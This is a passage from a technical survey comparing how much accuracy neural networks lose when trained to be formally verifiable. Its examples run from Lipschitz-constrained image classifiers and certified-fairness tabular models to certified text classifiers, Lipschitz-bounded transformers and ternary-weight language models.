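On CIFAR-10, the network trained for accuracy matches the 91.27% of CNN7 under standard training, so the constrained layers reduce accuracy by almost nothing at that level. On ImageNet, it scores about a point below an ordinary ResNet-18 less than a quarter of its size, so the layers probably reduce accuracy there. Requiring a margin lowered ImageNet accuracy by another 26 points in a network of the same size. This second network is also more robust, so the drop combines the effects of robustness and verifiability on accuracy.

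On a ResNet-34 with ImageNet-size images, training with the constrained layers took 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions at a batch size of 512 and 75% longer at 128. Prediction took 2% to 6% longer. An older method, based on the Cayley transform, made training more than four times slower and prediction almost five times slower.

Earlier work cited by Hu, Zou and colleagues shows that a classifier could in principle be correct and robust on every image in many standard datasets, so the loss of accuracy does not seem to be inherent in the images. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) attributes much of the problem to underfitting, because even large versions of LiResNet lacked the capacity to fit the CIFAR-10 training images closely.

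Lai and colleagues similarly show mathematically that a small Lipschitz constant limits how flexibly a network can fit a set of images, so training cannot enlarge every margin indefinitely. Their loss therefore gives less weight to images that already have a large margin, which leaves more capacity for the others. On ImageNet, this loss raised natural accuracy from 47.3% to 47.8% and certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Their new layers and a small change to the architecture together added 1.5 points to natural accuracy and 1.0 point to certified accuracy.

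### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

The next table lists the main steps since 2021 at radius 36/255 for networks trained without generated images. Most figures come from comparisons in the LipNeXt paper and by Lai and colleagues, who developed BRONet.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | CIFAR-10: natural / certified (%) | CIFAR-100: natural / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 2021 | 21 | 74.6 / 61.4 | 43.3 / 29.2 |
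| LOT, 2022 | 18 | 77.1 / 64.3 | 48.8 / 35.2 |
| AOL, 2022 | 136 | 71.6 / 64.0 | 43.7 / 33.7 |
| LiResNet, improved version of 2023 | 83 | 81.0 / 69.8 | 53.0 / 40.2 |
| BRONet, 2025 | 68 | 81.6 / 70.6 | 54.3 / 40.2 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 64 | 81.5 / 71.2 | 53.3 / 41.3 |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 256 | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 |

WideResNet-28-10, an ordinary network from 2016 with 36.5 million parameters, reached about 96% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The 2021 network was 21 points behind on CIFAR-10 and 37 behind on CIFAR-100. The 64-million-parameter LipNeXt is about 15 and 27 points behind, and the larger LipNeXt 11 and 23. A 512-million-parameter LipNeXt trained with generated images reached 92.7% natural and 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 63.6% natural and 55.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-100.

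AOL has the lowest natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the table, but it certifies 49.0% of images at an l2 radius of 108/255, compared with 43.3% for the larger LipNeXt. The differences partly reflect how strongly training favours large margins. The comparisons include no adversarially trained network at the same radius, so they don't show how much of the accuracy loss comes from making a network robust and how much from making it verifiable.

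### Results on ImageNet

LiResNet brought deterministic certification, meaning proofs that do not rely on random sampling, to ImageNet in 2023. In this table the certified radius is again 36/255, and the last column gives the natural accuracy of an ordinary network of similar size:

| Network | Parameters | Natural (%) | Certified (%) | Ordinary network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 83.1 (ConvNeXt-S) |
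| LiResNet, improved, with generated images, 2023 | 83 million | 49.0 | 38.3 | 83.8 (ConvNeXt-B) |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | 83.8 (ConvNeXt-B) |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 91.0 (CoCa) |

The gap to an ordinary network of similar size has narrowed only from about 38 to 34 points. The last comparison, with CoCa, is less even than the others because CoCa also learned from a huge collection of captioned images. CoCa's 91.0% dates from 2022, so the best ImageNet accuracy was at least that high in each later year. Against that figure, the gap fell from 45 points in 2023 to 42 in 2025 and 34 in 2026.

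LipNeXt's lead in certified accuracy is small when BRONet is also trained on generated images. BRONet then reaches 52.3% natural and 40.7% certified accuracy, with less than a twentieth of LipNeXt's parameters.

Training for a larger radius lowers accuracy much more. For radius 1, Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which reached 41.0% natural and 22.4% certified accuracy. Its natural accuracy is 16 points below that of their model for radius 36/255, but both figures are well above LiResNet's 18.8% and 14.2% at radius 1.

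### Why 36/255 and 2/255 are not comparable

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. An l2 radius of 36/255 allows one value to change by 36 brightness steps if the others stay fixed, while an l-infinity radius of 2/255 allows it to change by only two. But the l-infinity radius allows every value to change by two steps at once, which gives a change with an l2 length of 2 × √3,072, or about 111 steps, roughly three times the l2 limit. Each radius allows some changes that the other does not, so a network with higher certified accuracy at one radius is not necessarily better than a network certified at the other.

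An l2 proof also covers an l-infinity box if its radius reaches the corners of the box. On CIFAR-10, a proof at an l2 radius of 108/255 covers every change of up to 1.95/255 per value, so the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt must have a true robust accuracy of at least 43.3% at that l-infinity radius. The best interval-trained networks certify about 65% at 2/255, but their natural accuracy is three to six points lower than LipNeXt's 85.0%. LipNeXt's true robust accuracy could also be far above 43.3%, since most of the l2 ball lies outside the box.

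The usual ImageNet radius of 36/255 is small. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changing all of them by one brightness step gives an l2 distance of 388/255. If every value changes by the same amount, a proof at 36/255 therefore covers changes of less than a tenth of a step.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing keeps more accuracy on ImageNet, but it certifies a classifier built around an ordinary network, not the network itself. This classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation 0.5 and the top two labels have probabilities of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is about 0.64. The program estimates these probabilities from samples, so a certificate can be wrong, typically with probability up to 0.1%. Each image takes thousands to tens of thousands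 of runs, so researchers usually test on only a small part of ImageNet. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues removed the noise with a diffusion model before classification and certified 71% of their ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at less than a third of that radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports a further improvement. Part of smoothing's advantage is that it can use strong pretrained networks. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), for example, starts from a classifier with 88.6% natural accuracy, but certifies only 250 images.

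### Errors in deterministic certificates

Deterministic certificates avoid sampling error, but they can still be wrong if a program underestimates the Lipschitz constant. *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (2022) corrects its certificates because one common type of orthogonal layer is only approximately 1-Lipschitz. If each of 41 layers had a constant of 1.01, the network's constant could reach 1.5, and the guaranteed radius would shrink by a third.

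The usual estimate of a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the original code for GloRo, the training method on which LiResNet builds, that found exploitable errors. In one case, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that radius succeeded far more often than the certificates allowed. They also caution that LipNeXt's low-precision training makes its Lipschitz limit depend on the arithmetic of the whole training process, not only on final certification.

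## Tabular data and low-dimensional controllers

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, whereas a loan application or the state of an aircraft has between five and a few dozen. Small networks are often accurate enough for such inputs, and complete verifiers can check many of these networks with only light restrictions on training. Where researchers compared restricted networks with an unrestricted one, the best restricted network usually lost less than one percentage point of natural accuracy. But such comparisons are rare, and most studies of monotonic networks lack them.

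### Small networks and global properties

Three tabular datasets recur in this research. Adult contains census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 6,172 people arrested in Florida and is used to predict who will reoffend within two years. German Credit covers 1,000 loan applicants. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) used German Credit networks with 17 inputs and four layers of five neurons, and reports that even a network with 100 layers of 100 neurons was no more accurate.

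The properties to prove also differ from those for images. Individual fairness requires that changing only a sensitive feature, such as race or gender, never changes the prediction. Monotonicity requires, for example, that an extra prior conviction never lowers a predicted risk. A controller may have to keep the same output throughout a range of operating conditions.

Fairness and monotonicity usually have to hold over the whole input space, which is much harder to prove than robustness in a small box around one record. Zhang and Sun (2025) report in *Correct-By-Construction* that when Biswas and Rajan ran their fairness verifier, Fairify, on 25 ordinary classifiers, it found counterexamples for 19 and could not decide the other six. A better verifier could therefore have helped with at most six of the networks, and the other 19 needed different training.

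The usual strong baseline for tabular data is a boosted tree ensemble such as XGBoost, which sums the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

### Sparse power-grid classifiers

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, trained ReLU networks to classify power grid states as safe or unsafe. They compared dense and sparse networks twice, and in both comparisons a state is safe if the grid stays within its limits even after any one of several lines fails. To make each sparse network, they trained a dense one, then repeatedly set its smallest weights to zero and retrained it until 80% of the weights were zero.

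| Grid | Inputs | ReLUs | Natural, dense (%) | Natural, sparse (%) | Time, dense | Time, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 buses | 4 | 150 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 5.5 s | 0.3 s |
| 162 buses | 17 | 400 | 99.3 | 99.4 | over 50 min | 22 s |

The 9-bus times are averages for finding how far a state can move before the predicted class changes, while the 162-bus times are for a single query. The sparse 162-bus network shows no loss of accuracy whether one uses the 99.7% given in the paper's text or the 99.4% implied by its table of errors, which lists 17 mistakes in 3,000 test states.

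On the 9-bus grid, the half-point drop amounts to seven of 1,500 test states. The number of unsafe states that the network called safe rose from 11 to 15. One harder query was to find the largest region around zero generation and load in which the network always answers "safe". Sparsity cut the time for this query from 473 seconds to 2.1. The sparse network's region was slightly larger than the truly safe one, so the solver's proof, though correct, covers some unsafe states that the network calls safe.

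Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also remark that a larger sparse network can outperform a smaller dense one, so developers could start with a slightly larger network to offset the accuracy lost to sparsity. They take this from earlier work on pruning and did not test it directly, since their dense and sparse networks have the same number of neurons. Another of their results weakly supports it. The sparse 9-bus network keeps about 1,060 of its 5,300 weights. A dense network with a single layer of 150 neurons has 900 weights and reached at most 90.7%, seven points less than the sparse network, but the two also differ in depth. A fairer test would use a dense network with three layers of about 21 neurons, which has roughly as many weights as the sparse one. It might be just as quick to verify, since it would have only 63 ReLUs instead of 150.

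Faster verification also helped improve the 9-bus classifier. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis used the verifier to find 1,152 counterexamples near the training states, labelled them with a conventional grid calculation, and retrained the sparse network on them. Its natural accuracy rose from 97.8% to 99.5%, above the dense network's 98.3%. The dense network was not trained on the extra data, so this gain does not show that sparsity improves accuracy.

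Their hardest task had 29 inputs and used a more realistic model of the 162-bus grid. An 80% sparse network reached 90.5% accuracy on it, while always answering "unsafe" would score 76.6%. They trained no dense network for this task. On images, training for verifiability lowered accuracy much more on the harder dataset, so the losses on harder grid tasks may also be larger than the small ones on the easy tasks.

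### A binarized collision-avoidance controller

Lazarus and Kochenderfer trained binarized versions of one of the aircraft controllers that Katz and colleagues had verified. They checked a single query, with the speeds of both aircraft fixed:

| Network | Inputs | Loss | Time (s) | Property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-valued | real numbers | 1,203 | 41.44 | holds |
| Binarized | real numbers | 2,174 | 2.37 | violated |
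| Binarized | 8 bits each | 1,634 | 5.73 | holds |

Lazarus and Kochenderfer describe the speedup as about twentyfold. That is close to the ratio for the binarized network that violates the property, where the solver could stop once it found a counterexample. For the binarized network that satisfies the property, the speedup is about sevenfold.

Binarization raised the loss by 36% with 8-bit inputs and by 81% with real-valued inputs. Lazarus and Kochenderfer do not report how often each network gives the right advice, so the effect on accuracy is unknown. A network can have a higher loss and still choose the same manoeuvre, because the advice depends only on how its outputs rank. They also warn that rounding the inputs can change the controller's behaviour considerably.

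### Certified fairness

Zhang and Sun start training from a network that they have proved fair with Fairify. Its weights are close to zero, so it gives nearly the same output for everyone. During training, they randomly replace some people's sensitive feature with another value. If a feature has two values and they switch it half the time, it becomes random and the network can learn nothing from it. They choose the switching probability so that, on average, the updates do not make the network depend on the feature.

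They compared this method with standard training and three other methods, all with six-layer networks. The guarantees differ. LCIFR proves fairness near individual records, U-DIF proves it for populations similar to the data, and MILP limits how much the output can change. The table gives natural accuracy in percent, and its second column shows the network before any training:

| Dataset (sensitive feature) | Untrained | Standard | LCIFR | MILP | U-DIF | Zhang and Sun |
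|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (race) | 75.4 | 83.30 | 83.22 | 78.18 | 83.15 | 83.24 |
| Bank marketing (age) | 71.0 | 89.00 | 88.50 | 88.04 | 87.93 | 88.51 |
| German Credit (gender) | 75.55 | 75.50 | 75.00 | 75.00 | 70.49 | 75.00 |
| COMPAS (race) | 55.6 | 72.53 | 66.37 | 55.95 | 55.37 | 67.75 |
| Health claims (gender) | 68.0 | 80.70 | 80.90 | 70.07 | 68.93 | 80.70 |
| Law school (gender) | 73.7 | 84.41 | 84.40 | 75.74 | 83.96 | 84.40 |

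On five of the six datasets, Zhang and Sun's method lost at most half a percentage point of accuracy. The German Credit result is weak evidence, because standard training did not improve on the untrained network there, and half a point is one person in a test set of 200. On COMPAS, the method lost 4.8 points, or about 59 of the 1,234 people in the test set. MILP and U-DIF did no better there than the untrained network, to within half a point.

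The accuracy loss on COMPAS may not be caused by verifiability. A fair network cannot use race, so if race helps predict the recorded outcome, any fair network will lose accuracy, whether or not its fairness is proven. Comparison with a network that never receives the sensitive feature would separate the two effects, since such a network satisfies this definition of fairness without verification. Zhang and Sun did not include one, so their results do not show whether certified training has any advantage over removing the feature.

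Their guarantee is also weaker than a verifier's proof. The theorem shows that small updates preserve fairness on average, but actual training uses random samples and finite steps. They ran Fairify only on the untrained networks, and the run took 38 minutes for the Adult dataset. For the trained networks, they switched the sensitive feature of every person in the test set, and no prediction changed. With LCIFR, the prediction changed for almost half of the people in the law-school data.

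Training with the method for 100 epochs on Adult took about 122 seconds, 2% more than standard training, while LCIFR took about 497 seconds. Using a network with 8.4 million weights raised the fair Adult classifier's accuracy to 84.93%, but there is no standard network of that size for comparison.

*FETA* (2022) retrains an ordinary network on pairs of records that violate fairness. On a version of Adult, this lowered accuracy from 81.57% to 80.03% and the share of records with counterexamples from 89% to 15%. A separate step enforces fairness at each prediction. This step reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 73.23%, but *FETA* reports a drop of only 1.5% when the step is applied after retraining. Most of the loss therefore came from enforcing fairness on a network that had not learned it.

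### Monotonic networks

The simplest way to guarantee monotonicity is to forbid negative weights. In a ReLU network this is too strict, because the slope of the output can then never decrease as an input rises. The function 3·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 1) has a negative weight but is still monotonic. Its slope is 0 below x = 0, 3 between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. The slope would be negative only if the second ReLU were on and the first off, which no input can cause.

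Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a mixed-integer solver to verify that networks are monotonic. During training, they penalize negative slopes at 1,024 random inputs per step. The solver then looks for the lowest slope anywhere in the input space. If it cannot prove that this slope is at least zero, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. They split deeper networks into two-layer blocks and make each block monotonic, which is stricter than necessary but keeps the proofs small. Verifying a block with 100 neurons in its first layer took less than four seconds.

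Later methods need no solver. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) limits how steep a network can be and adds a linear term that is at least as steep, so the total slope cannot be negative. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) allows negative weights but pairs each with a mirrored activation, so that every path through the network still rises. The table compares these methods on COMPAS, on loan defaults, and on predicting the number of comments on blog posts:

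| Method | COMPAS, natural (%) | Loan defaults, natural (%) | Blog comments, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic XGBoost | 68.5 | 63.7 | 0.176 |
| No negative weights, 2020 | 67.3 | 65.1 | 0.168 |
| No negative weights, sigmoid, 2025 | 69.3 | 65.2 | 0.154 |
| Solver-certified, 2020 | 68.8 | 65.2 | 0.158 |
| Limited steepness, 2023 | 69.3 | 65.4 | 0.160 |
| Mirrored activations, 2025 | 69.5 | 65.4 | 0.149 |

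Every method in the table is monotonic, including XGBoost, so the table does not show how much requiring monotonicity reduces accuracy. The COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, which gives each accuracy a sampling error of about 1.3 points, more than the gap between most of the methods. Accuracy with the simplest restriction rose two points between 2020 and 2025, probably because the later version used sigmoid activations, which let the output level off. That gain is larger than the difference between the solver-certified network and the best one. Network size seems to matter little, since the 2023 method reached 69.3% on COMPAS with 37 parameters, while the solver-certified network had 23,112.

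*Monotonicity for AI ethics and society* (2023) reports that, on COMPAS, a monotonic model that adds up separate effects of the features was as accurate as an unrestricted fully connected network. This is plausible because a monotonic restriction can encode correct knowledge about the data. Liu and colleagues note that it may improve accuracy on new records if the real relationship is monotonic. The stability and sparsity penalties that researchers use on images do not encode such knowledge.

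### Rule-based networks and tree ensembles

Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, turned truth-table networks into weighted lists of rules for seven tabular datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. A rule might apply to people who were born in the UK, are unmarried and did not go to university. Before optional simplification, the list gives exactly the same outputs as the network. They report that the method beat most interpretable models, such as decision trees and logistic regression, and performed about as well as XGBoost and ordinary deep networks on two datasets. It probably did worse than XGBoost and deep networks on some of the others, since they claim parity on only two.

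The evidence comparing networks with tree ensembles is limited. Monotonic networks clearly beat XGBoost on loan defaults, by at least 1.4 points on a test set of about 70,000 records. But *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* lists the same XGBoost figures that Liu and colleagues reported five years earlier, so nobody seems to have retuned that baseline. Zhang and Sun's fairness comparison and the power-grid and aircraft studies include no tree ensembles.

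Trees may also no longer be the strongest baseline. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares XGBoost and TabPFN 2.5, a general-purpose pretrained network for tables, with networks trained on many tables to be fair between groups. Across 12 tasks, the mildest fairness setting lowered accuracy by 3.5% relative to XGBoost and 5.0% relative to TabPFN, which implies that TabPFN was more accurate than XGBoost. The strictest setting lowered it by 9.2% and 10.7%. These losses come from training for fairness without certification, so they don't measure the additional loss from requiring a proof.

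No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare sparsity, binarization, certified fairness and monotonicity on the same tabular datasets. Zhang and Sun compare only fairness methods, and *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* compares only monotonic ones. Zhang and Sun report a standard accuracy of 72.53% on COMPAS, and the best accuracy in the monotonicity paper is 69.5%. The experimental setups differ, so the three-point difference does not measure the accuracy lost to monotonicity.

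## Language models

A small change to a number in a table is easy to define, but words don't change by numerical amounts. Researchers who want to prove that a text classifier is robust must therefore first decide which rewordings the proof should cover. Small classifiers trained to withstand swaps of similar words lost four to eight percentage points of natural accuracy. Researchers have also measured how Lipschitz limits, ternary weights and sparse weights affect models that generate text, but most of that work had aims other than proof.

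### From synonyms to intervals

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) lets an attacker replace every word of a text with a similar one. (This is not the Jia who co-wrote the work on binarized networks.) Each word has at most eight substitutes, its nearest neighbours in a vector space built to keep antonyms apart. At test time, a language model also rules out substitutes that make the text much less likely. The median review in IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, still has about 10^31 allowed rewordings.

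A network reads each word as a vector, its embedding. Jia and colleagues enclose the embeddings of a word and its substitutes in the smallest box that contains them all. If "best" has the embedding (0.9, 0.2), "better" has (0.7, 0.3) and "finest" has (0.8, 0.6), the first coordinate lies in [0.7, 0.9] and the second in [0.2, 0.6]. These bounds then pass through the network as pixel bounds do.

The box contains many points besides the three words. One is (0.7, 0.6), which the proof has to cover even though the embedding of "worst" might be close to it. Jia and colleagues therefore pass the embeddings through a trainable layer before drawing the box, so that training can arrange similar words to fit tightly in a box. When they left this layer out, or drew the box before it, no convolutional network exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews, which is about what a classifier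 would get by always answering "positive".

Networks with attention also need bounds for the product of two intervals and for the softmax. The smallest and largest values of the product are among the four products of the intervals' endpoints. In a softmax, a word gets its largest weight when its own score is at its upper limit and all other scores are at their lower limits. If there are only two words and both scores lie between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. The intervals then allow both weights to be 0.73 at once, although the weights must add up to 1.

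A simpler way to guarantee robustness is to give all similar words the same embedding. But because similarity forms chains, 19,122 words in a vocabulary of 50,000 would share one embedding, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Accuracy on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks. Besides IMDB they used SNLI, where the network has to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The bag-of-words network averages the embeddings, the convolutional network (CNN) looks at short runs of words, and the LSTM reads the words in order. As an alternative to certified training, they tried data augmentation, which adds four random rewordings of each training text. Each cell below gives accuracy under attack, then certified accuracy, in percent:

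| Dataset and network | Standard training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6 / 0.8 | 34.6 / 3.5 | 70.5 / 68.9 |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9 / 0.1 | 35.2 / 0.3 | 75.0 / 74.2 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9 / 0.0 | 33.0 / 0.0 | 64.7 / 63.0 |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5 / 2.3 | 68.5 / 7.7 | 75.0 / 72.7 |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3 / 1.4 | 70.8 / 1.4 | 73.7 / 72.4 |

The attack is a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of reworded texts and repeatedly alters and combines them. For the certified CNN on IMDB, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy differ by only 0.8 points, so the intervals are nearly exact. The IMDB results come from 1,000 test reviews, which gives each figure a margin of error of up to about three points.

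Certified training lowered natural accuracy from 89% to 81% for the CNN on IMDB and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. These drops include the accuracy lost to robustness and to verifiability. Jia and colleagues did no adversarial training, because searching for damaging rewordings at every training step would have taken too long. Data augmentation cannot serve as a robust but unverifiable baseline on IMDB, because it left the networks far less robust than certified training did. On SNLI, where the attacker changes only one short sentence, its accuracy under attack came within three to seven points of certified training's, but almost none of that robustness could be proved with intervals.

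The certified CNN classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, lower than the standard network's accuracy on unseen reviews. Deeper and wider versions also underfitted, so a shortage of neurons does not seem to explain the lost accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimization or tighter bounds might help.

The certified CNN's remaining errors differ from the standard CNN's. Replacing "found" with "discovered" could change the standard network's classification of a review, but the attack often needed to swap many words. Against the certified network, the attack either succeeded after a couple of swaps or failed. Most of the successful attacks were on reviews that the network had classified with low confidence before any words were swapped.

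An epoch of certified training took two to four times as long as one of standard training. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took more than three hours.

### Pretrained networks and edits to the text

Interval bounds stop working on deep pretrained networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable result for them on BERT, a pretrained transformer, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The alternative is randomized smoothing, which for text means taking a vote among the model's predictions on randomly altered copies of the input.

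Smoothing can also reduce natural accuracy. SAFER, an earlier method that swaps words at random, added some robustness but lowered natural accuracy from 96% to 82%. The 2022 paper attributes this drop to chains of similar words that connect unrelated ones, the same problem that would give "good" and "bad" a single embedding. Its method, CISS, adds noise to the network's internal representation of the text. CISS certified 76.45% of reviews on IMDB and 90.58% on YELP, a collection of customer reviews. The IMDB figure is only about two points higher than the small CNN's from 2019, although the two experiments may not allow the same substitutions.

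An attacker might also add or delete words, or introduce typing errors. The Levenshtein distance covers these changes by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies smoothed classifiers for this distance by deleting tokens at random. If each token has a 90% chance of deletion and the attacker replaces two tokens, both replacements disappear from 81% of the copies, so the attack doesn't affect those copies. It can shift each class's share of the votes by at most 19 points. A class that led by 90% to 5% still leads by at least 71% to 24%. By the same calculation, the label can't change if the attacker replaces five tokens, but it might if the attacker replaces six.

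*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) presents LipsLev, a method for obtaining certificates without random sampling. LipsLev trains convolutional text classifiers that have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 with respect to character edits. If one edit can shrink the top class's lead by at most 1, a lead of 1.3 survives any single edit but might not survive two. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains that dividing each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant keeps the network's constant at or below 1. Computing a certificate takes one run of the network and is about 10,000 times faster than with earlier approaches.

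On AG News, a set of news articles in four equally common categories, LipsLev certified 38.80% of the articles against one edit and 13.93% against two, the equivalent of two typing errors. The two-edit result is worse than that of a classifier that always picks the same category, which is right on 25% of the articles and whose answer no edit can change.

### Lipschitz limits on transformers

Full-size transformers are much harder to constrain than small convolutional classifiers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforced a Lipschitz bound throughout the training of transformers that predict the next token. The largest had 145 million parameters and was trained on web pages.

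They had to change several components, because ordinary attention and layer normalization can amplify a small change without limit:

- Instead of adding a block's output to its input, Newhouse and colleagues take a weighted average, (N − 1)/N · x + (1/N) · block(x), where N is the number of layers. Its constant is 1 if the block's is.
- Attention divides its scores by d, the length of the query and key vectors, instead of the usual √d. It then has a known limit as long as its inputs stay small.
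- The GELU activation is divided by 1.1289, its steepest slope.
- There is no layer normalization.

After every training step, they also cap the factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector. This cap sets the trade-off between accuracy and the Lipschitz bound. In the following results, accuracy is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly, and the last column gives the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens:

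| Cap on each matrix | Training tokens (billions) | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.7 | none | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 10^110 | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| 16 | 2.8 | 10^264 | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 was 18 points less accurate than the baseline, a drop of almost half. Its loss was 1.77 higher, so on average it gives the correct token about a sixth of the probability that the baseline does. Newhouse and colleagues matched the baseline only by raising the bound to 10^264 and training on four times as many tokens.

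The bound grows so fast because it compounds from block to block. With 12 layers, a block with a Lipschitz constant of 13 gives a weighted average with a constant of (11 + 13)/12 = 2, and twelve such blocks in a row reach 2^12 = 4,096. Attention makes this worse because its own bound depends on how large its inputs can get, and once the weights can stretch vectors, the bound on input size also rises with depth.

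A bound of 10^264 is useless for certification. By the rule for image classifiers, a lead of 10 between the top two logits would guarantee a radius of about 7 × 10^−264. In standard double precision, a computer cannot distinguish 1 from a number within about 10^−16 of it, so the certificate covers no possible change to an ordinary input. The bound of 10^110 is also useless, even though the model with that bound had already lost three points of accuracy.

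Even the bound of 10 constrains individual predictions only weakly. It limits the root-mean-square change in the logits, which averages over the whole vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, a single logit can move by about 224 (√50,000) times that average if the others stay fixed. A bound of 10 therefore allows one logit to move more than 2,000 times as far as the input did. Moreover, an attacker on text replaces whole tokens. If two tokens have perpendicular embeddings of size 1, swapping one for the other moves the input by 1.4, far beyond any radius that this bound could certify.

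Accurate transformers may be much less sensitive than these bounds imply. The activations of the most accurate constrained model never exceeded 160 in the test batch, about a thousandth of the baseline's maximum, which suggests that its true constant is far below 10^264. Newhouse and colleagues used a simple method that combines the worst case of each component, and they point to tighter methods that they did not try. A certificate must still use a proven bound, even if the true constant is modest.

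Small models on simple text did much better. A transformer with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 predicted the next character in Shakespeare's works with 60% accuracy. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger unconstrained baseline. The comparison favours the constrained model, because Newhouse and colleagues trained it with a newer optimizer, Muon, and say the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Across 2,400 training runs on Shakespeare and CIFAR-10, Muon gave both lower losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW, the usual optimizer.

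### Binary and ternary weights

Restricting weights to a few values has reduced accuracy far less than imposing a small Lipschitz bound. The first version of BitNet, a family of language models, used weights of 1 and −1. A later version, BitNet b1.58, also allows 0. Its name refers to the roughly 1.58 bits (log₂ 3) of information in a choice among three values.

*The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024) compares this ternary version with full-precision models based on the design of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. At three billion parameters, the ternary model had a slightly lower perplexity, 9.91 against 10.04. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among ten tokens. The ternary model's loss was about 0.013 lower. It averaged 50.2% on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks, against 49.7% for the full-precision model.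 It scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on four of the tasks and 1.1 to 2.7 points higher on the other three, so the two models were about equally accurate. The ternary model needed 3.55 times less memory and ran 2.71 times faster.

Larger ternary models scored higher, averaging 44.3% at 700 million parameters, 45.4% at 1.3 billion, 50.2% at three billion and 51.2% at 3.9 billion. The largest still used less than a third of the memory of the full-precision model with three billion parameters.

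Parity at three billion parameters could disappear with longer training, which packs more information into each weight. In *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a ternary model with two billion parameters on four trillion tokens, about 2,000 per parameter. They report that it performs on par with leading full-precision open models of similar size in language understanding, mathematics, coding and conversation. This is encouraging for ternary weights, but the comparison is not controlled, because other developers trained the full-precision models with different data and methods. Ma and colleagues also kept a full-precision copy of the weights during training, so the savings apply only to the finished model.

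### Why 8-bit activations block the SAT encoding

On CIFAR-10, binarization lowered natural accuracy by 3 to 15 points, whereas ternary weights seem to have almost no effect on a language model's accuracy. One likely reason is that the image networks also had binary activations, while BitNet's activations have 8 bits, or up to 256 values. *LLMPi* (2025) notes that self-attention in the original BitNet also stays at 8 bits because layers like attention need higher precision to keep their accuracy.

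With 8-bit activations, a neuron no longer reduces to one count and one threshold. If a neuron has weights of 1 and −1 and its two inputs are whole numbers from −128 to 127, the difference between the inputs has 511 possible values, and the next layer receives that difference rounded to 8 bits instead of a yes or no.

A SAT formula can still represent such a neuron. Each activation becomes eight true-or-false variables with weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128. But distinguishing 256 output levels takes 255 thresholds, or an equivalent circuit that adds binary numbers digit by digit. In a layer with 2,000 inputs, that circuit has to handle sums from about -256,000 to 256,000. Jia and Rinard's solver is fast because it uses counts with thresholds as low as 2 or 3, and this encoding has no comparable advantage.

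Ternary weights save energy and time by making the multiplications in the linear layers trivial. But multiplication by a fixed weight was not what made verification hard, and attention still contains products, exponentials and divisions.

### Sparse weights for readable circuits

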